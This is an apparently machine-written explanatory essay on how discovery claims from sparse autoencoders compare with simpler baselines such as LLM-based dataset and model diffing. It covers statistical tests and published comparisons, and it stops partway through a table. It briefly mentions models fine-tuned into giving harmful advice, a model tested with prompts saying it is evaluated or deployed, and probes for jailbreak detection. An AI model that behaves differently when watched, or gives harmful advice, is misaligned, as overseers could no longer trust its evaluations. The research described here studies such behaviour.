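# Baselines for Unsupervised Discovery in Language Models and Datasets Without Sparse Autoencoders

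## What a discovery claim says and what it should be compared with

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can name. Since 2023, SAEs have been among the most popular tools of interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Because researchers don't specify in advance which parts an SAE should find, its defenders recommend it for discovering things no one had thought to test for, such as a bias in a model, an artefact in a training set or a habit in a chatbot's answers.

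A discovery claim is the claim that a method found a true and useful pattern that its user had not specified beforehand. It implies both that the pattern exists and that the method deserves credit for finding it. That credit depends on a comparison with other methods, even in a study that ran only one, because counting words in the same texts, clustering the texts or asking a language model to summarise them might have revealed the same pattern.

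### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in layers, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector x. This vector contains a lot of information about the token in its context, but its individual coordinates, the "neurons", are hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, using overlapping directions in the space of activations.

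An SAE recodes x as a longer vector a and then tries to rebuild x from it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder: it multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant and applies a function σ that turns low values into zeros. The second line, the decoder, produces the reconstruction x̂. Training pushes x̂ towards x. Since a has more entries than x, the network could do this by mere copying, and so the designers add a sparsity constraint, under which only a few entries of a may differ from zero for any one token. One way to impose it is a penalty in the training loss,

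L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where a larger λ drives more entries to zero. Another, TopK, keeps the K largest entries and discards the rest. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out a third variant, JumpReLU, which lets an entry through only when it reaches a learned threshold. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses that one.

Each entry of a is a latent. Its direction in activation space is the corresponding column of W_dec. When the latent is active, the decoder adds that direction to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's strength.

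Latents have no names after training, so Jiang and colleagues use a common method to label them. They show a language model ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that do not, and ask what the activating ones have in common. The answer, such as "mentions of dogs", becomes the latent's label. Their SAE, which the company Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 have labels. The automated interpretability score grades a label by how well a language model can use it alone to predict which texts activate the latent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that SAEs also produce plausible-looking latents on networks with random weights, so the score needs careful interpretation.

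Individual labels can also be wrong, and any error in a label carries over to a discovery claim that uses its wording. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified Italian places almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989 (AUC measures classification, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, for mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French.

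### Two uses of the same tool

Some studies apply an SAE to the target model, the model under investigation, and researchers read the latents as evidence of what that model computes. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. A model had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers concluded that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and interventions on the activations supported this conclusion.

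In the other kind, the SAE is applied to a reader model, which is used only to process texts from any source so that the SAE's latents can tag them. Jiang and colleagues passed answers by Grok-4 and nine other frontier models through Llama 3.3 70B and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in a question more often than the others. This finding is about Grok-4's answers and supports no conclusion about its activations, which they did not examine.

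Tagging whole documents requires one more step, because an SAE works token by token. Jiang and colleagues take, for each latent, its highest activation over all tokens of the document. The resulting vector is the SAE embedding. Here is a toy case with invented numbers, three latents and two very short documents:

| Latent | A: Sorry / my / dog / ate / it | Highest in A | B: Please / help / my / dog | Highest in B |
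|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of dogs | 0 / 0 / 3.1 / 0.8 / 0 | 3.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Requests for help | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1.9 / 2.2 / 0 / 0 | 2.2 |
| Apologies | 2.4 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0.3 | 2.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

Document A becomes (3.1, 0, 2.4) and document B becomes (2.7, 2.2, 0). If only presence counts, the vectors become (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Both documents mention dogs, but only A apologises and only B asks for help. With two collections of thousands of documents each, we can compute the share of documents in which each latent is active, subtract one collection's share from the other's, and rank the latents by the difference. An ordinary dense embedding also turns a document into a vector, but its individual coordinates have no readable meaning. The SAE vector is readable but loses some information, since the maximum is the same whether a dog is mentioned once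 or in every sentence.

The right baselines depend on whether a claim is about texts or about a target model's computation. Any method that works on text could find a pattern in texts, so all such methods are candidate baselines. A claim about the model's computation needs evidence from inside the model, and its baselines are mostly other ways of choosing directions in the same activations.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

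The case for SAEs as discovery tools grew out of a run of bad results. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers on a model's activations) for 113 tasks and found that adding probes on SAE latents to a practitioner's existing methods brought no improvement. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAEs did worse than simple baselines both at detecting given concepts and at steering a model towards them. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests under new kinds of jailbreak, found that an ordinary linear probe generalised better than SAE probes, and made SAE research a lower priority. SAE steering results have since improved a little. Jørgensen and Hansen, who select and label latents with the help of human-tagged forum posts, come close to the fine-tuning baseline in *AxBench*, though still not to plain prompting.

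Peng and colleagues accept the bad results on probing and steering but argue that they don't extend to discovery. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a named concept and acts on it, whereas in discovery the concept is the output. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks on a headline.

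They also give reasons why results should differ between the two settings. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so the latents hold less information about a token than the original activation, which puts a classifier built on them at a disadvantage. Prompting steers well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. For discovery, however, an SAE supplies a long but finite list of fairly precise candidates, and its mistakes surface later. Once a latent has led to the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can annotate the headlines for protest directly, without using the activations. If the latent fails to activate on half of the protest headlines, it would make a very poor detector, but the harm to the hypothesis is limited.

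Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed the interpretation of the probing results on different grounds in a public exchange with the DeepMind team. The team had treated sparse probing, in which a classifier may use only a few latents, as a test of whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which is hardly a hypothesis about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the probing result had been one reason among several, along with failures at other tasks and defects in the SAEs themselves. The researcher added that the size of the gap still mattered, because the linear probe had found a useful direction for harmful intent and the SAE had not, but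 granted that most of the attractive applications of SAEs so far were in hypothesis generation and discovery.

Marks and Peng and colleagues seem right that an SAE's loss to a probe is little evidence of what the SAE would find without labelled examples. A probe learns from such examples, and a person who does not yet know a concept has none to offer. But this does not show that SAEs are good at discovery, or that they are better at it than other methods. Peng and colleagues observe that the baselines from the negative studies are poorly equipped to list unknown concepts, but those baselines were not designed for that task. SAEs should be compared with procedures that were. Peng and colleagues report such comparisons for one of their two main examples, generating hypotheses about labelled texts. For the other, the rhyming couplet, they report interventions, which support the finding but do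 not show that only an SAE could have led to it.

Two findings by Kantamneni and colleagues show how easily a sparse autoencoder can get sole credit for a discovery that a simpler method could also make. The first concerned CoLA, a standard collection of sentences with grammaticality labels. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text also fired on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, they disagreed with a quarter of the labels. The second finding concerned a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, where a latent that fired mostly on full stops separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then tried plain logistic regression on the raw activations. It also flagged mislabelled CoLA sentences, and when they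 ran the logistic regression classifier for human and ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

The two cases do not show that SAEs are unnecessary. In both, the researchers already knew what there was to find when they ran the baseline, and a clue is easier to notice when you know what to look for. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent also classified better than logistic regression did. An SAE also breaks a task into many latents that a person can inspect separately, whereas a baseline classifier gives one direction per task. Still, the cases make Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts less clear, because a probe for a known concept (whether a machine wrote the text) led to the discovery of an unknown one (the final full stop).

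### Null controls and rival methods

Two kinds of comparison can determine how much credit a method deserves. A null control keeps the procedure but replaces the learned part with something random, to show what score the procedure reaches without learning. A rival method is a different procedure given the same data and task, to show whether the discovery needed an SAE.

In a classic null control from 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis reported regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components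 of its activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment with above-chance accuracy. A statistical correction removes false positives that come from running many tests. Other effects remain because they are large relative to chance, even though the same method would show effects at least as large on a random network. To identify those, the paper recommends also running the full analysis on a random network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the SAE itself, freezing the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest.

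*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a typical rival method, in which language models propose, in words, how the behaviour of two other models differs. A null control cannot replace a comparison with a rival method, because an SAE may beat a random version of itself by a wide margin and still find less than a language model that reads the texts. A tie with the random version does not make a confirmed pattern false. If random directions would also have turned up the full stops, the full stops are still in the dataset, but the discovery can't be credited to the SAE's training.

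When another method beats SAEs, Marks distinguishes two lessons. If the task turns out to have an easy solution, it was a poor way to show the value of SAEs. If the winning method doesn't examine the model's internals, the result also counts against interpretability as a whole, because examining them was unnecessary. A probe whose direction someone studies is a borderline case, in which the credit goes to another interpretability technique instead of SAEs. Marks would group a probe used only as a classifier with methods that don't examine the model's internals.

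### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both methods in a comparison should have access to the same data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with baselines on 60 datasets. When both read only the last token of a text, the SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes could use every token but the baselines still used only the last one, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that also used every token. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from giving the baselines less of the text. The researchers ask others to put as much effort into tuning baselines as into tuning the SAE.

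The methods being compared must also be allowed the same number of guesses. If each guess independently has a 10% chance of hitting a real pattern by luck, the chance of at least one hit is 41% with five guesses, 65% with ten and more than 99% with fifty. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compares a tool-using agent with other ways of naming the concepts in an activation vector, and requires exactly five guesses from every method. Jiang and colleagues allow each method at most ten hypotheses.

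The methods being compared should also use the same language models to write and judge hypotheses. In their comparison of model answers, Jiang and colleagues relabelled the top 200 latents and passed the labels to a language model, which wrote the final hypotheses. They were therefore comparing a language model that read a list of latents with one that read the answers. With a stronger writer, the SAE method could win even if the SAE contributed nothing. The judge, a language model that checks whether a proposed property holds in given texts, should be the same for every method, but its biases can still affect the result. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* averages the ratings of three judges from different companies when it scores how interesting a hypothesis is. *Retrieval is Enough* scores the concepts twice, once against the passage and once against concepts that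 human annotators had listed.

Jiang and colleagues report that generating hypotheses with language models alone used two to eight times as many tokens as their SAE method, including relabelling. This ratio leaves out the training of the SAE, which they took ready-made. It is relevant to a team that already has a suitable SAE and twenty comparisons to run, since one set of SAE embeddings serves all twenty, but not to a team that would have to train an SAE for a single comparison.

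Finally, searching through more candidates produces more false finds. If two collections of texts did not differ at all and someone tested each of the 61,521 labelled latents at the 5% level, about 3,000 would look different by chance. The solution is to select candidates on one part of the data and report results on another. Kantamneni and colleagues do this for probes: they pick the best method for each task on validation data and score it on separate test data. In the comparison of model answers by Jiang and colleagues, the judge rereads the same answers that the hypotheses came from, which catches bad labels but not differences that arose by chance in the sample. That danger is small for Grok-4's habit of clarifying ambiguities, because the gap was 20 percentage points on 1,000 prompts, and the standard error of a difference between two independent samples of that size is at most about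 2.2 points. A 5-point gap between two frequencies near 50% would also pass the usual 5% test, but it would be far from convincing if it had been picked from sixty thousand candidates, and confirming it would require new answers.

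## How a language model describes the difference between two datasets

For a pattern in texts, such as Grok-4's habit of clarifying ambiguities, the most direct rival to an SAE is a language model that reads some of the texts and writes down what sets them apart. This task is dataset diffing: finding properties that are more common in one set of texts than in another. The standard method dates from 2022, when a language model could read only a handful of texts at once. It divides the work between a proposer, which guesses at differences from a small sample, and a judge, which checks the guesses on a larger one. For two sets A and B, the full procedure has five steps:

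1. Sample a few texts from each set and put them in one prompt.
2. Ask the proposer for properties that hold more often in A. Repeat with fresh samples until there are several dozen candidates.
3. Merge candidates that mean the same thing.
4. Ask the judge whether each candidate property is present in each of several hundred further texts, which the proposer should not have seen.
5. Subtract the share of B with the property from the share of A, rank the candidates by the difference, and discard those that chance could explain.

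A wild guess by the proposer does little harm because it fails in step 4. But the procedure can't recover a property that the proposer never mentions, because the later steps only test properties that were proposed.

### From five sentences to a thousand prompts

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, with GPT-3 as the proposer. GPT-3's prompts could hold 2,048 tokens, enough for five texts from each set. Five random texts may not show the difference, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and drew some samples from the texts it classified with the most confidence. Thirty samples with two completions each gave 60 candidate descriptions. The judge, a question-answering model, compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set, in both orders. For each pair, it output whether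 the first text was, for example, more positive than the second. The researchers kept the five candidates that separated the sets best.

They tested the system on 54 classification datasets with human-written descriptions of the positive class, and counted a success when one of the five descriptions came close to a human one. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded on 4 of the 54 without fine-tuning or the judge. Adding the judge raised this to 17, and fine-tuning the model on example hypotheses as well raised it to 33. The largest GPT-3, also fine-tuned, succeeded on 41.

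These figures measure the recovery of known differences. A result on SUBJ, a dataset that several papers had used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences, comes closer to a discovery. The system described the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" class as plot summaries. The researchers then checked the original paper and found that the sentences did come from those sources. Like the mislabelled CoLA sentences, this was a defect in a well-known dataset, and here a language model found it without an SAE.

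Some differences between datasets are real but of no use to the user. Someone who compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about style, for example, doesn't need to hear that they cover different subjects. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. They tested this on synthetic pairs of datasets that also differed in a more obvious but irrelevant way, such as language. GPT-4 named the relevant difference in 27% of cases with both the goal and the judge, 15% with only the judge, 8% with only the goal, and 5% with neither. A result found this way can still count as a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, because the user supplies only the question.

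The 2023 system also added formal statistical testing. Zhong and colleagues split each dataset into an exploration half for the system to use and a validation half for checking its output. The system produced 3,296 discoveries on 675 real problems. The researchers picked 21 discoveries by hand and paid crowdworkers to check each on fewer than 200 validation texts. Of these, 13 passed a test that corrected for the number of hypotheses, including the discovery that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The other discoveries can't be assumed to pass at the same rate, because the researchers chose candidates that looked likely to pass.

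Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, adapted the method to images in a system called VisDiff. In each of three rounds, one model captions 20 images from each set and GPT-4 proposes ten differences from the captions. The judge is CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into vectors in a common space. The distance between an image and a phrase gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. On 50 hard pairs of image sets, such as people practising yoga and people meditating, VisDiff's top description was right 61% of the time, against 54% without the ranking by CLIP. Accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 63% to 49% when the researchers mixed the sets so that the property held in 70% of one and 30% of the other. That gap of 40 points is still much larger than the gaps in the five discoveries that Zhong and colleagues present in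 detail, which were 8 to 16 points by the crowdworkers' ratings.

Comparisons of chatbots have an extra advantage because two chatbots can answer the same prompts. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows GPT-4o such pairs of answers and asks for axes along which they differ, such as formal to friendly. It merges overlapping axes by clustering their embeddings and having GPT-4o prune the list. Two judges then decide which answer in each pair lies higher on each axis. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and the system counts a tie if the judge's verdict depends on the order. Finally, the system asks for new axes based on the pairs that the current axes fail to tell apart.

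In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a classifier that used the axes to identify which model had written an answer rose from 68.7% accuracy after one round to 80.3% after three. A list of ten common differences that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers reached 72.1%, more than after a single round of reading. This list works much like a null control for the reading step. It also predicted which answer users preferred as well as the three-round version did, at about 61%.

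The language-model method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* no longer draws its hypotheses from a small sample. A language model reads the two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts and notes how they differ. The notes are clustered by their embeddings, a language model turns each cluster into one hypothesis, and a judge tests the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each hypothesis, the paper reports a frequency f, the share of prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one model, and an accuracy, the share of those prompts on which that model is the one the hypothesis predicted. The net difference between the models is f × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100% therefore has the same net difference as one with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 51.7%, though the first is much better evidence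 of a distinct habit.

### Testing a proposed difference

Suppose the judge finds a property in 180 of 500 texts from A and in 120 of 500 from B, and the proposer has read none of these texts. The difference and its standard error are

p_A − p_B = 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.12

SE = √(0.36 × 0.64 / 500 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 500) ≈ 0.029

The difference is 4.2 standard errors from zero. If the sets did not differ, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 3 times in 100,000 (p ≈ 0.00003).

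If the proposer supplied 40 candidates, however, this p-value needs a correction for the number of tests. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates. The 12-point difference survives it easily, but the correction reverses the verdict on weaker results:

| Property present in A and B | Difference | Standard error | p for a single test | p after correction for 40 |
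|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 500 and 120 of 500 | 12 points | 2.9 points | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| 180 of 500 and 150 of 500 | 6 points | 3.0 points | 0.04 | 1 |
| 54 of 150 and 36 of 150 | 12 points | 5.2 points | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With 500 texts from each dataset and a hypothesis that holds for 36% of those in A, the gap between the datasets must be about 5.8 percentage points for the hypothesis to pass if it is the only one tested, and about 9.4 if it is one of 40 being tested.

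The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict for exploratory work. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It sorts the 40 p-values in increasing order and compares the k-th with k/40 of the chosen rate. At a rate of 10%, a candidate with p = 0.043 misses its threshold of 0.0025 if its p-value is the smallest, but meets the threshold of 0.045 if 17 others are smaller.

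The standard error above assumes the texts in A and B are independent. If they are answers to the same 500 prompts, only the prompts on which the two models differ carry information about the difference. Suppose the property appears in both answers for 90 prompts, only in A's answer for another 90, and only in B's for 30. The difference is still 12 points, but its standard error falls to 2.1 points. A paired analysis can therefore detect smaller differences.

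None of these corrections helps if the judge tests candidates on the same texts the model used to propose them. The automatic judge in the 2023 system did test candidates on the exploration half, but each prompt included only a few of the thousands of texts in that half, so the overlap was small. A current model can read an entire dataset before proposing candidates, which makes held-out texts more important.

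### Where the procedure fails

Rare properties are the easiest to miss. If a property occurs in 3.4% of A, a sample of five texts contains an example 16% of the time, and a sample of 20 about half the time. Repeated sampling helps, but each prompt then shows at most an isolated example, which the proposer has little reason to mention. Reading every pair of answers to 1,000 prompts should yield about 34 examples, perhaps enough to form a cluster. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the method found a habit of giving harmful advice that appeared on 3.4% of held-out prompts, or 17 of 500. In all 17, the behaviour came from the correct model, which gives a p-value of about 0.00002 and remains significant after correcting for 40 candidates. A behaviour on 1% of prompts would appear in only five of the 500, too few to reach significance even in a single test. Cheaper models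 would help there by making it affordable to collect and judge more answers, but a larger context window would not.

Adding more text to a prompt can make the results worse. Dunlap and colleagues found that VisDiff improved with the number of captions up to 20 and then got worse, and they suspected that GPT-4 missed information in the middle of long prompts. That result is from 2023 and may not hold for current models. By 2026 Jiang and colleagues could give a language model 1,000 texts at once to search for correlated properties, but its findings still changed when they shuffled the texts. In 2023 tests by Zhong and colleagues, including the goal in the prompt raised the share of fully relevant proposals from 52% to 79%. Dunlap and colleagues warn that repeated runs of VibeCheck can produce different axes. A method that reads each pair of answers separately avoids the effect of text order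 within one long prompt, but its prompts still need careful wording.

Vague proposals cause trouble because text has no agreed units of variation. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a participant asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always Joe and the dog always Fido, and the participant wondered whether that made the stories similar. VibeCheck's prompt for merging axes gives "content quality" as a bad example because it is unclear what high quality means. The system also drops axes on which its two judges barely agree, but this filter is imperfect. Agreement was lower on the use of personal pronouns, which anyone can count, than on humour. Stronger models have not removed the problem. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* still grades how abstract each hypothesis is, and treats only the relative grades as informative.

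Suppose the judge recognises 80% of real cases and wrongly reports the property in 10% of the other texts, at the same rates in both sets. The measured difference is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true one, so the judge understates a real difference but doesn't create a false one. But errors that are more common in one set can create false differences. Zhong and colleagues warned their crowdworkers not to mark "the breakfast is good" as true of a review that only praises the flight. If a judge makes this mistake in 10% of enthusiastic reviews, and 90% of A and 50% of B are enthusiastic, it will report a false 4-point difference in how often reviews praise the breakfast. Testing more reviews will make that difference more statistically significant. A proposer that also associates enthusiasm with good breakfasts is likely to suggest this difference.

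Some blind spots seem to come from the models themselves. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings on human and ChatGPT answers with those of 200 human annotators. VibeCheck recovered most of the differences the annotators listed but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts. Dunlap and colleagues attributed this omission to a shared weakness, since the proposer was also a GPT model. The language-model method of 2026 did report invented facts, but in models damaged by fine-tuning, where they may have been easier to see. A better judge reduces such errors, but the safest check uses no language model. For example, VisDiff had suggested that images from Stable Diffusion 2 often have frames or borders, and Dunlap and colleagues confirmed this with an edge detector, which found long, straight white lines in 13.6% of those images and in 5.4% of images from version 1.

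The remaining problem is cost. Testing 40 candidates on 1,000 texts takes 40,000 judgements, and comparing every pair among ten datasets means 45 such comparisons, or 1.8 million judgements. Each pair has its own candidates, so most of the work has to be repeated. Cheaper models lower the price of each judgement but not the number needed. In May 2023 Zhong and colleagues put the cost of generating candidates at about $2.40 per problem with GPT-4 and $0.80 with GPT-3.5, which did equally well on their synthetic test. Human checks cost about $1,500 for 21 discoveries. SAE embeddings avoid much of the repeated work, which partly explains the cost advantage that Jiang and colleagues report, but other embeddings can avoid it too. For example, CLIP encodes each image once, and VisDiff can then compare the stored vectors with any number of new phrases, although CLIP is unreliable on details such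 as which of two objects is on the left.

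## SAEs and language models compared on the same model outputs

Two research groups have compared SAEs with language models at model diffing, the search for systematic differences between models. Each group gave both methods the same chatbot answers and compared the differences they reported, using only the models' outputs. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the SAE method found larger differences and used fewer tokens. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues rebuilt both methods for *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* in February 2026 and found that they performed about equally well.

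### The case for the SAE

Jiang and colleagues began with datasets whose differences they already knew. One contained 500 chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 different tones, and the other contained film descriptions labeled by genre. For the texts in each tone or genre, the SAE's answer was Goodfire's labels for the five latents whose frequency differed most between those texts and the comparison texts. GPT-5 gave 1 point for a match with the true tone or genre, 0.5 for a related answer and 0 for anything else. The SAE averaged 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on genres.

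The researchers did not run the two language-model baselines from the main experiment on this test. But when they showed GPT-5 both datasets and asked for one sentence on the main difference, it scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres. The grader was told to use the closest match if an answer listed several items, so the SAE apparently had five chances to match and GPT-5 had one.

An earlier write-up by the project's two first authors lists the top latents for a few of these tones. For the casual tone, the first label was about casual slang. For "funny", the top three labels were about young adults' social activities, flirtatious or offensive content, and friendly teaching. One of the top three for "organized" was about the software framework Qt. For these last two tones, someone who did not already know the tone would have had to go back to the texts to identify it.

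The main experiment had no ground truth. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from ten frontier models and looked for behaviors specific to Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model it was built on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt stating that it was being evaluated or deployed.

The SAE method ranks latents by how much more often they are active in the target model's answers than in other models' answers. With nine comparison models, it subtracts the highest of their activation rates from the target's, so a latent scores above zero only if it is active more often for the target than for every other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels the top 200 latents and writes the hypotheses. A judge then checks every answer for each hypothesized property, and a hypothesis counts as verified if the judged frequencies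 differ by more than 1 percentage point.

In both baselines, Gemini 2.5 Flash first reads the models' answers to one prompt at a time and notes how the target model's answers differ. The summarising baseline condenses these notes in batches of 100 prompts and then writes up to ten hypotheses. The clustering baseline embeds the notes, sorts them into ten clusters and writes one hypothesis per cluster.

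The SAE's hypotheses had larger judged differences on average. Its best-known result, Grok-4's habit of clarifying ambiguities, showed up in a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had mentioned no basket, answered it under several readings and asked for more context. But the lists of verified hypotheses show that the baselines also found a version of this habit:

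| Habit, with its lead over the nearest other model in points | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 clarifies or anticipates ambiguities | 20 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Grok-4 invites further interaction | 46.3 | (part of the hypothesis above) | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B uses tables | 38.1 | 7.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B gives a short summary | 2.6 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B produces garbled special characters | 35.4 | not found | not found |
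| Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with a friendly phrase | 50.9 | not found | 13.1 |

The SAE method did better in the last row because its hypothesis was more specific. It named an enthusiastic affirmation such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!", while the clustering baseline described engaging and often reassuring opening remarks. Many models open with something engaging, so the vaguer wording shrinks the measured difference. In the row on short summaries, both baselines did better because they named the "TL;DR" section, while the SAE method described a broader habit of answering directly. The garbled characters are the clearest example of a difference that only the SAE method reported.

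Averages over such lists need careful interpretation. For Grok-4, the verified hypotheses average a difference of 33 points for the SAE method, 15 for clustering and 11 for summarising. Part of the SAE method's lead comes from counting two closely related habits separately, offers of further help (46.3 points) and requests for more context (45.6 points). Three small differences of 2.7 to 4.2 points lower the clustering baseline's average, although reporting small differences alongside large ones does not harm the user.

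Jiang and colleagues also measured coverage, which avoids this problem. Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one hypothesis fits only the target's answer. The SAE had higher coverage in the three comparisons with many models, but equal or slightly lower coverage in the comparisons of two. The share of hypotheses that the judge verified showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that a language model's notes on whole answers lose detail when it merges them, whereas latents form a fixed list whose counts can be added up. They conclude that language models remain useful for the simpler comparisons.

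The cost advantage was also largest with many models:

| Tokens used to generate hypotheses | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets among ten models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Evaluation and deployment prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The ratio is seven or eight in the first row, because the baselines reread every model's answers for each target. Elsewhere it is about two. It also depends on how efficient the experimenters make the baseline. In the version Nick and Lily described, the summarising baseline used 3.3 million tokens to compare LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, nearly five times as many as the SAE. The later version used half as many, while the SAE's total stayed the same.

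### Why a frequency difference can mislead

Kempf and colleagues object to ranking hypotheses by the difference in frequency, because this number mixes up how common a behaviour is with how well it tells the two models apart. A behaviour with frequency f and accuracy acc is stronger in the predicted model on a share f·acc of the prompts, and stronger in the other model on a share f·(1 − acc). The net difference is therefore

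f·acc − f·(1 − acc) = f·(2·acc − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.10. A behaviour that appears on every prompt, in the predicted model 55% of the time, also scores 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.10. On 500 prompts, the rare behaviour would split 50–0 in favour of the predicted model, and the common one 275–225. If neither model were more prone to the behaviour, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 2 in a quadrillion for the rare behaviour and about 3% for the common one. The common behaviour's result would not be statistically significant after correcting for 40 hypotheses, and the behaviour would be little help in telling which model wrote an answer.

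The objection matters much less when the difference is large. Since f can't exceed 1, a net difference d implies an accuracy of at least (1 + d)/2. The judge used by Jiang and colleagues rates answers one at a time, but the same algebra applies if f counts the prompts on which only one of the two answers has the property. Grok-4's 46-point lead in inviting further interaction therefore implies an accuracy of at least 73%. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold for a verified hypothesis at a difference of 1 point, which guarantees an accuracy of only 50.5%. A difference that small is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 independent answers from each model and a property present in 5% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. Several verified hypotheses about LLaVA-Next, from both the SAE and the baselines, have differences between 1 and 2 points.

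### The second comparison

Kempf and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compared two models at a time, in three settings:

- Qwen 2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, which makes the model give harmful advice on other subjects too.
- Gemma 2 9B before and after fine-tuning to assume, without being told, that the user is a woman.
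- The stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of its successor, where nobody knew the differences in advance.

The judge saw both answers in random order and did not know which model the hypothesis favoured. Besides frequency and accuracy, the comparison measured interestingness and abstraction, which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 graded from 1 to 5. Interestingness is how valuable the difference would be if it were true, based on its likely impact, novelty and specificity and on whether it suggests a next step. Abstraction ranges from patterns in single words or punctuation marks to general behaviour, such as how a model deals with uncertainty. A higher abstraction grade isn't necessarily better, because a very abstract hypothesis may be impossible to test.

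Some of the hypotheses that the paper gives as examples appear below, with net differences in percentage points.

| Changed model and method | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference | Interestingness | Abstraction |
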